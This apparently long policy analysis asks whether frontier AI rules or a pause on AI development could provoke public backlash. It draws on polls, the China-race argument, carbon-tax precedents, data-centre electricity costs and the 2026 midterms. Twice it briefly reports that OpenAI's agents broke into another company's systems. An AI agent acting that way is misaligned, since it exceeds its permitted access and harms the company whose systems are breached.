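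Arnold's theory requires voters to connect a loss to a decision, and Trump was making that connection for them by blaming the election. He was still doing so on 25 November, when Fiallo (2026), in *Trump, 80, Spews Delusional Reason Markets Are Tanking*, countered that Republicans still held the White House and both chambers of Congress. The new members hadn't taken their seats, so they had cast no votes that could be blamed. Voters had at least three explanations to choose from (the election, high interest rates and an overpriced market) and probably tended to pick the one that suited their party.

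An actual pause would be easier to blame. If shares fell by 8 per cent on the day Congress passed it, most savers would accept that the pause had caused the fall, whether or not they supported the law. If AI shares had already collapsed, savers would lose less from a pause and could reasonably blame the market. But they would blame a pause at the top of a boom for the whole fall, including losses that would have happened without it.

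The companies could also find it hard to escape blame for a slowdown that their own leaders had requested. Trump asked in September why they wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If Anthropic or OpenAI campaigned against a pause, they would have to explain why they now considered a slowdown ruinous after supporting one in September. Chipmakers such as Nvidia would be better placed to lead the opposition because they have more to lose and didn't call for a slowdown.

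Past market falls suggest that savers rarely revolt. In 2022 the Nasdaq fell by a third as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Most people could have blamed the Fed for much of that loss, yet no mass movement demanded lower rates to protect shareholders. Inflation worried people more, and many presumably accepted that the Fed had to act. Supporters of a pause would need the public to see AI risk in a similar way.

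Politicians may give in long before savers organise. After Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025, the S&P 500 fell by about 12 per cent in four trading days, and bond markets began to fall too. On 9 April he suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days. No election had forced him to, and the large protests that week were about much more than tariffs. If a pause on AI caused a similar fall, it could also make officials retreat before ordinary voters mounted a mass backlash.

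## Would slower progress or fear of China turn voters against the rules?

Slower progress alone would probably annoy few Americans, because most think AI is developing too fast. Fear of China is more likely to turn voters against the rules. Most people still choose caution over staying ahead of China when pollsters offer the two, but the public is divided over slowing or pausing AI development. Poll respondents also don't have to pay for the policies they choose. Research on carbon taxes suggests that support would fall considerably if they did, or if opponents ran a well-funded campaign about the price.

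### How the China argument works

Most voters wouldn't care if a frontier developer such as OpenAI said that an audit would cost it $10 million. But if the company said that the audit would let China overtake the United States, the loss would seem to fall on the whole country, including people who own no shares and never use a chatbot. In Wilson's terms, the China argument makes an entrepreneurial policy look majoritarian. Politicians can also use the argument before a rule has affected anyone's bills, products or savings.

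President Trump has made this argument repeatedly. In November 2025 he warned that China could win if states overregulated AI, and he suggested a single federal standard, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US*. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reported that he was still arguing that the United States must beat China when AI executives asked for regulation in September 2026. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

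Others have used the China argument against the government's own restrictions. In June 2026, while Fable 5 was unavailable, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the way to win the race was to be pro-innovation, adding, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Companies make the same case. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI warning the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

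The best version of the argument about China accepts that AI is dangerous, so it could persuade even a voter who is terrified of AI. China's government censors and monitors its citizens, and it would probably use more capable AI for its armed forces and for hacking. If Chinese developers are close behind, an American pause would make China more likely to build a dangerous system first, rather than prevent one from being built. Giving up its lead might also leave the United States with less to offer in later negotiations.

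The argument about China is stronger against some rules than others. Writing a report takes a developer a few hundred hours, which can't plausibly decide a contest between two countries. An order that holds back one model for 45 days could set its developer back by that long, but its American competitors could carry on. A pause of several years that bound only American companies could give away the United States' whole lead. Trump's warning about the states doesn't distinguish between these kinds of rules, even though the frontier laws in California and New York require only disclosure.

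### Would fewer rules keep America ahead?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Many critics dispute that there is a race, but Abiri accepts it for the sake of argument and asks whether deregulation would help a country win. The case for deregulation depends on three assumptions that Abiri thinks are wrong: that the lead would last, that the rules slow companies down a lot, and that getting ahead without safeguards would make the country safer.

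On the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Companies copy each other's methods quickly, so a country that abandons its safety rules may gain only a few months. On the second, Abiri relies mainly on research about pollution. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed that research and found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage companies to invent cleaner technology.

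The third assumption is about what would happen to the winner. Abiri expects unregulated AI to make hacking and disinformation easier in the near term. Later it could help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually a country might win the race by building a system it can't control. If every government drops its safeguards for fear of the others, all of them end up in more danger. The title refers to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that a nuclear attack would destroy both sides.

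The reply on safety is the most convincing, especially since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any Chinese involvement. The point about short leads is also a reason against slowing down, because a delay of a few months could be enough to lose a lead that short. The best Chinese models that anyone can download are still some months behind the leading American ones. And if AI is beginning to help build its successors, as Amodei believes, a small lead could grow.

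Abiri's evidence on pollution rules is a good answer to the claim that reports and audits will cripple American companies. It hardly applies to a pause, which is meant to slow them down, so supporters of a slowdown need another answer to the China argument. Amodei has one, though it is harder to explain in a campaign advert than "don't let China win". He would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, and he has long wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, which would give American companies more time to spare.

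### What people choose in surveys

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment on 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Governments or technology firms would write it, and it would apply nationally or internationally. The survey software combined these features almost at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered.

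People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. The other two features each made a difference of only about 3 points. The 12 points are harder to interpret than they look, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so people's choices revealed nothing about it. If q is the share of choices that went to safety when the aims differed, then roughly

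0.57 × (q − (1 − q)) = 0.12

which makes q about 0.6. People picked safety six times in ten and innovation four times in ten. That is a clear preference, but a smaller one than the headlines of most American polls suggest.

The preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US. It was modest in India, and in China it was too small to be statistically significant. Chinese respondents were nonetheless among the most supportive of regulating AI in general. The study therefore gives little reason to expect the Chinese public to press its government for a slowdown, which is a problem for anyone hoping that the US and China will slow down together. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs, whom legislators probably hear from most, cared less about safety relative to innovation.

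American pollsters have asked about similar choices in very different words. Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and its head of product, Swartz, described the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In September 2026, the Politico Poll surveyed more than 2,000 adults (summarised in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*), and *Trump and AI*, an online poll, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling project, asked its question in June 2024.

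| Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Whether safety or innovation is their top priority for AI | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
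| Politico, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity | Split |
| America's New Majority Project, June 2024 | Whether rapid American development or a Chinese lead is the greater risk to Americans' safety | 43% a Chinese lead, 36% rapid development |

The public looks much keener on a race when survey questions ask about leadership without mentioning any trade-off. In a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and 37 per cent gave it a 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concluded that the public agrees with the White House that winning should be a top national priority. That conclusion goes too far, because respondents could have given 10 out of 10 to any number of other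 goals.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* found less enthusiasm for US leadership in AI among 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026. Forty-three per cent thought it extremely or very important for the country to lead, and 22 per cent thought it not too important or not important at all. When AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults that September to rate several goals for the government, about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was highly important. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

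### Why the answers differ

Most people want both safety and leadership, which doesn't show up when a survey makes them choose one. In a Change Research survey from March 2025, a majority wanted stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Swartz takes this to mean that voters care about both and usually put safety first when the two conflict. Some voters may not believe they conflict, which would make it easy to agree in theory to give up a lead.

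The wording can also make one option much more attractive. "Innovation" is abstract, and few people can say what they would lose if there were less of it. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to address this by first describing benefits such as economic growth and a battlefield advantage, along with the risks. Fox's pollsters gave the careful option no disadvantage, so respondents could easily assume that a careful country would stay ahead anyway. The Politico question presented falling behind as a consequence of caution, and it found no large majority for caution.

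America's New Majority Project pushed people in the other direction. Its pollsters first told respondents that slowing AI could lead to "China and the Chinese Communist Party" becoming the world leader, then asked which of two dangers was greater. They didn't offer managing the risk carefully as an answer. Even so, the danger from China led by only 7 points, and 22 per cent said they didn't know.

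We can't tell from these polls exactly how much mentioning China reduces support, because they come from different years and samples and their questions differ in several ways. A pollster could measure the effect by asking two random halves of a sample the same question and mentioning China to only one half, but none of these pollsters did.

Pew Research Center found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats consider American leadership highly important. Party loyalty probably explains some of the difference. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that people often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's views. If Trump kept calling a slowdown a gift to China, more Republicans might turn against it without having lost anything themselves.

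So far he hasn't persuaded many people. In a UMass-Amherst poll described in Zapler's *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (2026), 57 per cent gave Trump poor marks on AI and 23 per cent approved. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites an October Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters want new regulations. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds also back a federal AI agency and government safety tests, despite industry warnings about China.

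Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. Republicans had a small lead on handling it in a New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, Democrats led by 23 per cent to 21 in an AP-NORC poll, with 39 per cent trusting neither party (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Opinions could harden quickly if one party adopted a pause and the other campaigned against it.

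Age may matter as much as party. Fifty-six per cent of Americans aged 65 and over told Pew that leadership was highly important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. Older people vote more reliably, so the China argument probably works better on voters than on the public as a whole.

### Support for slowing down or pausing

In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right, and 8 per cent said it was too slow. These figures suggest that most people would welcome an enforced slowdown if it had no other effects. Labow reported that 76 per cent of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans, despite Trump's opposition to a slowdown. The October survey of frequent users showed that people who rely on AI tend to want more regulation too.

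A pause is more divisive. In the Politico Poll, 48 per cent of people agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify pausing its development (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). The table shows how each candidate's voters in the 2024 presidential election answered.

| | Pause development | Keep building powerful AI for its benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Harris voters | 58% | 28% |
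| Trump voters | 44% | 40% |

Slightly more Trump voters wanted to pause than to continue, even though Trump had rejected a slowdown that week. But 63 per cent of all respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, so at least 15 per cent must have believed this without supporting a pause. Some may have been thinking of China, and others may have doubted that a pause could work. Few can have thought the companies invented the danger to sell products, because only 26 per cent of the whole sample called the companies' warnings a marketing stunt.

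People who said yes may also have imagined very different pauses, since a pause could last six months or twenty years and China might or might not observe it. Someone who would accept a short pause under a treaty might be furious about a long one that bound only American companies. The 48 per cent is best treated as the level of support at the start of a campaign in which opponents would attack the least popular version.

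Support also depends on how dangerous people think AI is. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examined a survey of 1,099 Americans from mid-2023. People who saw more risk in AI, or trusted the government more, were more likely to support slowing it down, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Support for a pause could therefore fade if the pause succeeds, because several years without a catastrophe might make AI seem less dangerous.

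### What happens when people have to pay

None of these surveys described what people would pay or lose under a rule. There seems to be no published experiment that measures how many people still support a frontier AI rule when it comes with a price or a lost feature.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) shows how researchers could design one. Each participant made six choices between two imaginary AI subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions differed in monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed a plan's appeal and converted this into money:

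value of a feature = effect of the feature on appeal / loss of appeal per extra dollar

Suppose keeping conversations away from human reviewers adds 0.6 to a plan's appeal, and each extra dollar a month subtracts 0.2. The protection is then worth $3 a month to a typical customer. Researchers could replace the privacy features with an outside audit, a filter that sometimes refuses harmless questions, or a model that is a year out of date.

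Even that experiment would measure what people buy rather than how they would vote. Paying for privacy protects the buyer, but preventing a catastrophe also protects people who chose the cheaper plan. By Olson's logic, many customers would refuse to pay for the safer model on their own but would vote for a law that made everyone pay, so the experiment would understate support for a law. It could also miss people who dislike every plan on offer, since the privacy study excluded "neither plan" answers from its estimates.

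Carbon taxes offer better evidence because governments have proposed them. In November 2018, AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute asked Americans whether they would support a monthly fee on their electricity bills to fight climate change. Fifty-seven per cent said they would support a $1 fee, but 23 per cent would support $40. By 2023, the share willing to pay $1 had dropped to 38 per cent.

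More than four in ten people in 2018 refused even the smallest fee, $12 a year, which is trivial to most households. They may have objected to being charged at all, or doubted that the money would do any good. A disclosure rule that added 8 cents a month to a subscription could lose some supporters for the same reasons if companies listed the charge as a fee. A one-year pause could reduce a household's future pay by $105 a month, based on Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI's benefits. That is far more than the $40 that most people rejected, but few would notice the loss.

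Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016, with 59 per cent against, and a carbon fee in 2018, with 57 per cent against. Opponents of the 2018 fee spent more than $31 million, most of it from oil companies. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, by the economists Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor, estimates that the campaigns reduced support by 20 percentage points. Dislike of higher energy prices explained the opposition in the average precinct, while ideology explained most of the difference between precincts.

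If a campaign against an AI pause did the same damage, support would fall from 48 per cent to 28. Support for a power to block unsafe AI systems would still be 61 per cent, down from the 81 per cent that Verasight found. These figures are only illustrations, and the real losses would depend on what opponents could show voters. Oil companies could point to the price of petrol. A company fighting a disclosure law could point to an added cost of only a few cents, so it would probably appeal to fear of China instead.

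People can also reject a policy because they misjudge what it would cost them. After the Yellow Vest protests, the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked French people about a carbon tax that would return all its revenue in equal payments to every adult. Most overestimated how much they would lose, and many wrongly thought the plan would hurt the poor most. People would misjudge the cost of an AI pause even more easily, because economists disagree enormously about how much AI will raise incomes.

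Voters can become more tolerant of a policy once it exists. Washington's legislature passed a carbon-pricing law in 2021 without a referendum, and opponents later blamed it for adding as much as 50 cents to a gallon of petrol. In 2024 they put its repeal on the ballot, and 62 per cent of voters chose to keep the law. By then the state was spending the law's revenue on things like public transport, and repeal would have cut that funding. An AI pause would raise no money, so it would be harder to defend in the same way.

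Climate research also bears on whether a treaty would calm fears of China. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, the UK and the US about hypothetical climate agreements. Support rose as more countries took part and fell as household costs went up. But Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found little sign, in the US and 25 other countries, that people wanted their own country to cut emissions less because others were cutting less. Voters may care about reciprocity less than politicians assume. AI is a harder case, though, because many people would expect a country that kept developing it to become a military threat.

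### Would falling behind cause a backlash?

Pew found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12 per cent thought the United States was. Another 18 per cent called it a tie, and a third weren't sure. The belief that China is ahead is probably wrong, but it hasn't produced a movement to deregulate AI. Opponents of the rules may have trouble frightening people with the prospect of China taking the lead, because many think it already has.

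The closest thing to a real test came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones. Trump called it a wake-up call, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in a day. Ordinary Americans responded by downloading DeepSeek's app, which RAND noted became the most popular in both Apple's and Google's stores. Two months later, Change Research found that a majority still supported stricter rules, even if competitiveness suffered. But DeepSeek hadn't clearly overtaken its American rivals, and there was no American frontier AI law for voters to blame.

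Falling behind China lacks most of the features that help explain past backlashes. It wouldn't interrupt anyone's day as the seat-belt interlock did, or burden some people much more than others as the French fuel tax did. Most voters couldn't see it happening and would have to hear about it from politicians and companies. But if a Chinese model overtook the leading American models during a pause, voters could much more easily connect the lost lead to the pause.

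Politicians can win votes with a fear like this even when it has no basis. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the Republicans of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in nuclear missiles. Soon after he became president, satellite photographs showed that the United States was well ahead. Voters couldn't count Soviet missiles, just as they can't easily compare secret AI models now. But the fear of falling behind led to demands for more spending, and voters afraid of China might also prefer more public money for AI research to weaker safety rules.

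For now, few voters care enough about AI for either side's argument to decide many votes. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that a poll of 1,502 registered voters in September 2026 ranked AI last of 13 issues. The poll's sponsor, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat, had no reason to make AI look unimportant. People who rank AI last are unlikely to punish a legislator for losing ground to China, or to defend a pause once it starts to cost them money. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Zapler cites, 48 per cent of voters said the cost of living would matter most to their vote in the midterms. A pause that led to layoffs or smaller pensions would become part of that issue, giving people with no opinion on AI a reason to vote against the pause.

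## Is AI itself already imposing the costs that people notice?

Building AI already costs some American households far more than any frontier rule now in force does. Data centres probably add several dollars a month to electricity bills in parts of the country, and AI companies' demand for memory chips has made computers more expensive. Many voters want to stop data centre construction. Their anger makes a backlash against AI regulation less likely for now, but they are mostly angry about electricity, land and jobs, which frontier rules barely affect.

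### Electricity bills

A new data centre can raise household electricity bills in two ways. The utility may build power lines and substations for it and recover the cost from all its customers. The data centre also competes with households for the output of existing power plants, which pushes up the wholesale price until somebody builds more plants.

New demand can also lower bills, because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, at an average of 10 cents each. Data centres then buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If serving them adds $100 million to the yearly cost, the average price falls to 9.2 cents. If it adds $400 million, the price rises to 11.7 cents. Regulators decide how to divide the cost among customers, so households can pay more even when the average price falls.

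The clearest evidence of an increase comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. Its territory includes northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. The price per megawatt was about $29 a day for the year beginning in June 2024 and $270 a day for the year after. A household that uses 2 kilowatts (0.002 megawatts) at the peak is responsible each month for roughly

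0.002 × daily price × 30

which rose from $1.74 to $16.20. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's $14.7 billion total to existing and planned data centres. At that share, they account for about $10 of the household's $16. This is more than a hundred times the 8 cents a month that a deliberately high compliance bill would add to a ChatGPT subscription. An auction in December 2025, for the year beginning in June 2027, reached the highest price allowed, $333.

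The monitor's estimate compares the real auction with a hypothetical one without the data centres. Supply was also tight because old plants were closing, new ones were waiting years for a connection, and PJM had begun to count gas plants as less reliable. With more supply, the same data centres would have raised prices much less.

The national picture is more disputed. Average household electricity prices rose by about 30 per cent between 2020 and 2025, only a little faster than prices in general. Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and colleagues found that states where electricity use grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. In North Dakota, use grew by almost 40 per cent and the inflation-adjusted price fell. The researchers blamed higher prices elsewhere mainly on things like ageing equipment, wildfires and the cost of gas.

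Their data end before PJM's higher auction prices reached customers, though, and growth in demand becomes more expensive once a grid has no spare capacity. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities estimated in 2025 that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average American electricity bill by 8 per cent by 2030, or about $12 a month, and by more than 25 per cent in parts of Virginia. The pressure is likely to continue after that. Built In's *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America’s Next Political Fault Line* cites a 2026 assessment in which the organisation that oversees the North American grid's reliability expects new data centres to cause most of the growth in demand over the next ten years.

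Electricity bills meet the test for costs that provoke backlash because they arrive every month and few people can avoid them. Hardly anyone can work out how much of their bill is due to AI, but politicians will offer an answer. GZERO Media noted that Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 race for governor of Virginia after promising to make data centres "pay their fair share".

### Computers and jobs

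Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the working memory in the world's phones and computers. AI chips need a faster kind called high-bandwidth memory. Micron has said that a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each gigabyte made for a data centre can mean about three fewer for laptops and phones.

In December 2025 Micron announced it would stop selling memory directly to consumers in order to supply larger customers. The same month Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, raised the price of one model from $120 to $145 and blamed AI's demand for memory.

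AI is only one cause of higher memory prices. These prices have always swung sharply, and manufacturers cut production in 2023 after making too much. Most people buy a computer or phone only every few years, and shops rarely explain why prices have risen. People will complain about the price, but few will organise over it.

Jobs matter much more to people. American employers attributed about 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025, less than 5 per cent of all the cuts they announced, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The true number could be higher, because some employers would rather not mention AI, or lower, because others may cite it to make ordinary cost-cutting sound modern. Economists at Stanford have found that employment among the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen relative to other workers, but a graduate who never gets an interview can't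 tell whether AI was the reason.

Fear of losing jobs to AI is far more widespread than the known job losses, and AI executives have encouraged it. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Voters who hear this from the head of an AI company can blame the industry without prompting from a politician. When Emerson College Polling surveyed 1,100 likely voters in July 2026, 63 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 14 per cent were more excited than concerned.

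### Why residents organised

The construction boom looks like a good example of Wilson's client politics. The profits go mainly to AI companies, their suppliers, landowners and builders, while millions of people each pay slightly more for electricity. At first the companies also avoided attention, as Wilson would have expected. More than 30 states quietly exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax. Developers often had local officials sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents might hear about a project only shortly before the vote.

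Opposition organised anyway because some of the costs are concentrated. Someone in New Jersey who pays $10 more a month has little reason to attend a meeting about a data centre in Virginia. People living next to the site have much more reason to go, because they may face years of construction, constant noise from cooling systems and generators, and competition for water. They are in the same position as a neighbourhood in the path of a new highway, one of Wilson's examples of a concentrated cost.

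Neighbours are also easier to organise than electricity customers because they know each other, notice who turns up, and may need to persuade only a few members of a county board. Some already had organisations. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years before the 2026 votes.

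Unions that want construction work and councils that want tax revenue often support data centre projects, so local fights can turn into interest-group politics. But residents with a lot to lose also attract publicity, from which other people learn why their own bills might be rising. A politician can then take up the cause of millions of customers who would never have organised themselves.

Opposition to data centres grew quickly in 2026. Emerson found that 63 per cent of likely voters opposed data centres in or near their community in July, up from 42 per cent the previous December. Support fell from 33 to 27 per cent. Opposition was highest among people with postgraduate degrees, at 79 per cent, compared with 37 per cent among those with a high school degree. Since educated people also tend to use AI more at work, many opponents probably use AI themselves.

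On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and went against the industry in 40 of them. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 21 of the measures in Ohio, where five towns banned data centres outright and four banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A measure in Wisconsin requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Voters sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns.

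The figure of 40 out of 41 overstates national hostility, because a town is more likely to hold such a vote if opponents have already organised there. Some of the measures were also only advisory. But the hostility extends well beyond these towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres. The day after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity.

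### What the midterms show

Data centres were a bigger campaign issue than the models running in them. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races for Congress and governor. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him. Annie Andrews won a Senate seat in South Carolina after nicknaming her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline".

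The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its public guidance to outside groups for almost half of the key battleground races. It particularly wanted to attack Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data-centre developers, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Was this the AI election?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Republicans used the issue too, with a Trump-backed super PAC criticising Democrats for their links to data centres. Catastrophic risk also came up. One Montana advertisement featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction.

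However, few voters named AI as their main concern. When a New York Times/Siena poll asked an open-ended question about the most important issue in deciding their vote, fewer than 0.5 per cent said AI or data centres, compared with 22 per cent for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent considered AI the country's most important problem. Hashim and colleagues still think that AI influenced votes by adding to worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption.

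That influence is hard to separate from everything else that helped the Democrats. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centres helped them win. GZERO Media (2026), in *Three takeaways from the US midterm elections*, attributes the result to living costs, the war in Iran and Trump's deportation policies. The two accounts overlap, since an electricity bill is a living cost. Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas, so Brown and Andrews might well have won without mentioning data centres. Better evidence would come from a comparison like the one in Milan, between voters near a proposed data centre and similar voters who live far from one.

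AI companies and their investors also tried to influence the result directly through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the fund Greg Brockman helped finance, wants light federal rules that override state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

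Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in June, over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future, which is backed by the industry, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future was much more cautious after that. By late October, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive November race was $4.8 million for Graham in South Carolina, who lost. It reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).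 It finished the campaign with just over $20 million of the roughly $100 million it had started with.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, says the pro-safety groups "won big", which seems too generous. Bores lost despite the groups' money, and Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races also lost. A high win rate wouldn't prove much anyway, since a group can raise it by donating to candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the crypto industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. It matters more for frontier rules that legislators have less reason to fear the AI industry's money.

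### Would this anger protect frontier rules?

Anger about AI should help protect frontier rules from backlash in the short run. Voters who already blame AI for their electricity bills are unlikely to sympathise with a company that says a safety law will cost them money. Opponents of these rules have also helped to link them to data centres. In September Trump complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Someone who dislikes a nearby data centre may conclude that Trump is wrong about safety rules as well.

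Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act within a few months, one that requires tests and government approval for the most powerful models. Large Democratic majorities make passage easier, although Trump could still veto the bill. Even without a new law, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) tells companies to expect more congressional investigations.

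But people can oppose a data centre without supporting frontier rules. Emerson asked about construction in or near people's own community, and someone can object to that while using Claude all day and wanting the next version as soon as possible. Opponents of data centres and supporters of frontier rules may also be different people. Graduates were the most opposed to data centres in Emerson's poll, but they put less weight on safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

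Politicians may also respond to the anger with measures that do nothing about catastrophic risk, because voters can see a lower electricity bill but not a disaster that an audit prevented. In late September, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, the only AI measure Congress seemed at all likely to pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

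The Democrats who will control Congress are divided over what to do about AI. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes progressives who want moratoriums and protection for workers, moderates who would rather have developers pay local communities, and another group that wants independent audits of frontier models. The paper argues that Democrats will need policies that people feel in their daily lives before the 2028 election. By that standard, an audit law is a poor use of a legislator's time. Attaching it to a popular bill on electricity or jobs would help, but it might then fail with that bill.

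A moratorium on data centres would limit the computing power available to train new models, much as an enforced slowdown would, but it is a clumsy substitute. Developers could build abroad, or use their existing data centres for training and leave less capacity for customers, who would then face higher prices or tighter usage limits. A moratorium would not require anyone to test a model or protect it from theft, and a local one would not stop developers from training a dangerous model in the next state.

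A pause on training might lower household bills more than an audit law would, because developers would need fewer new data centres and less memory. Its supporters could then offer voters a benefit they would notice. But the savings would take time, and some customers might pay more at first. If a utility has already built power lines for a data centre that the developer cancels, it may try to recover the cost from its other customers, including households. Some states now reduce this risk by requiring large customers to pay for much of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it.
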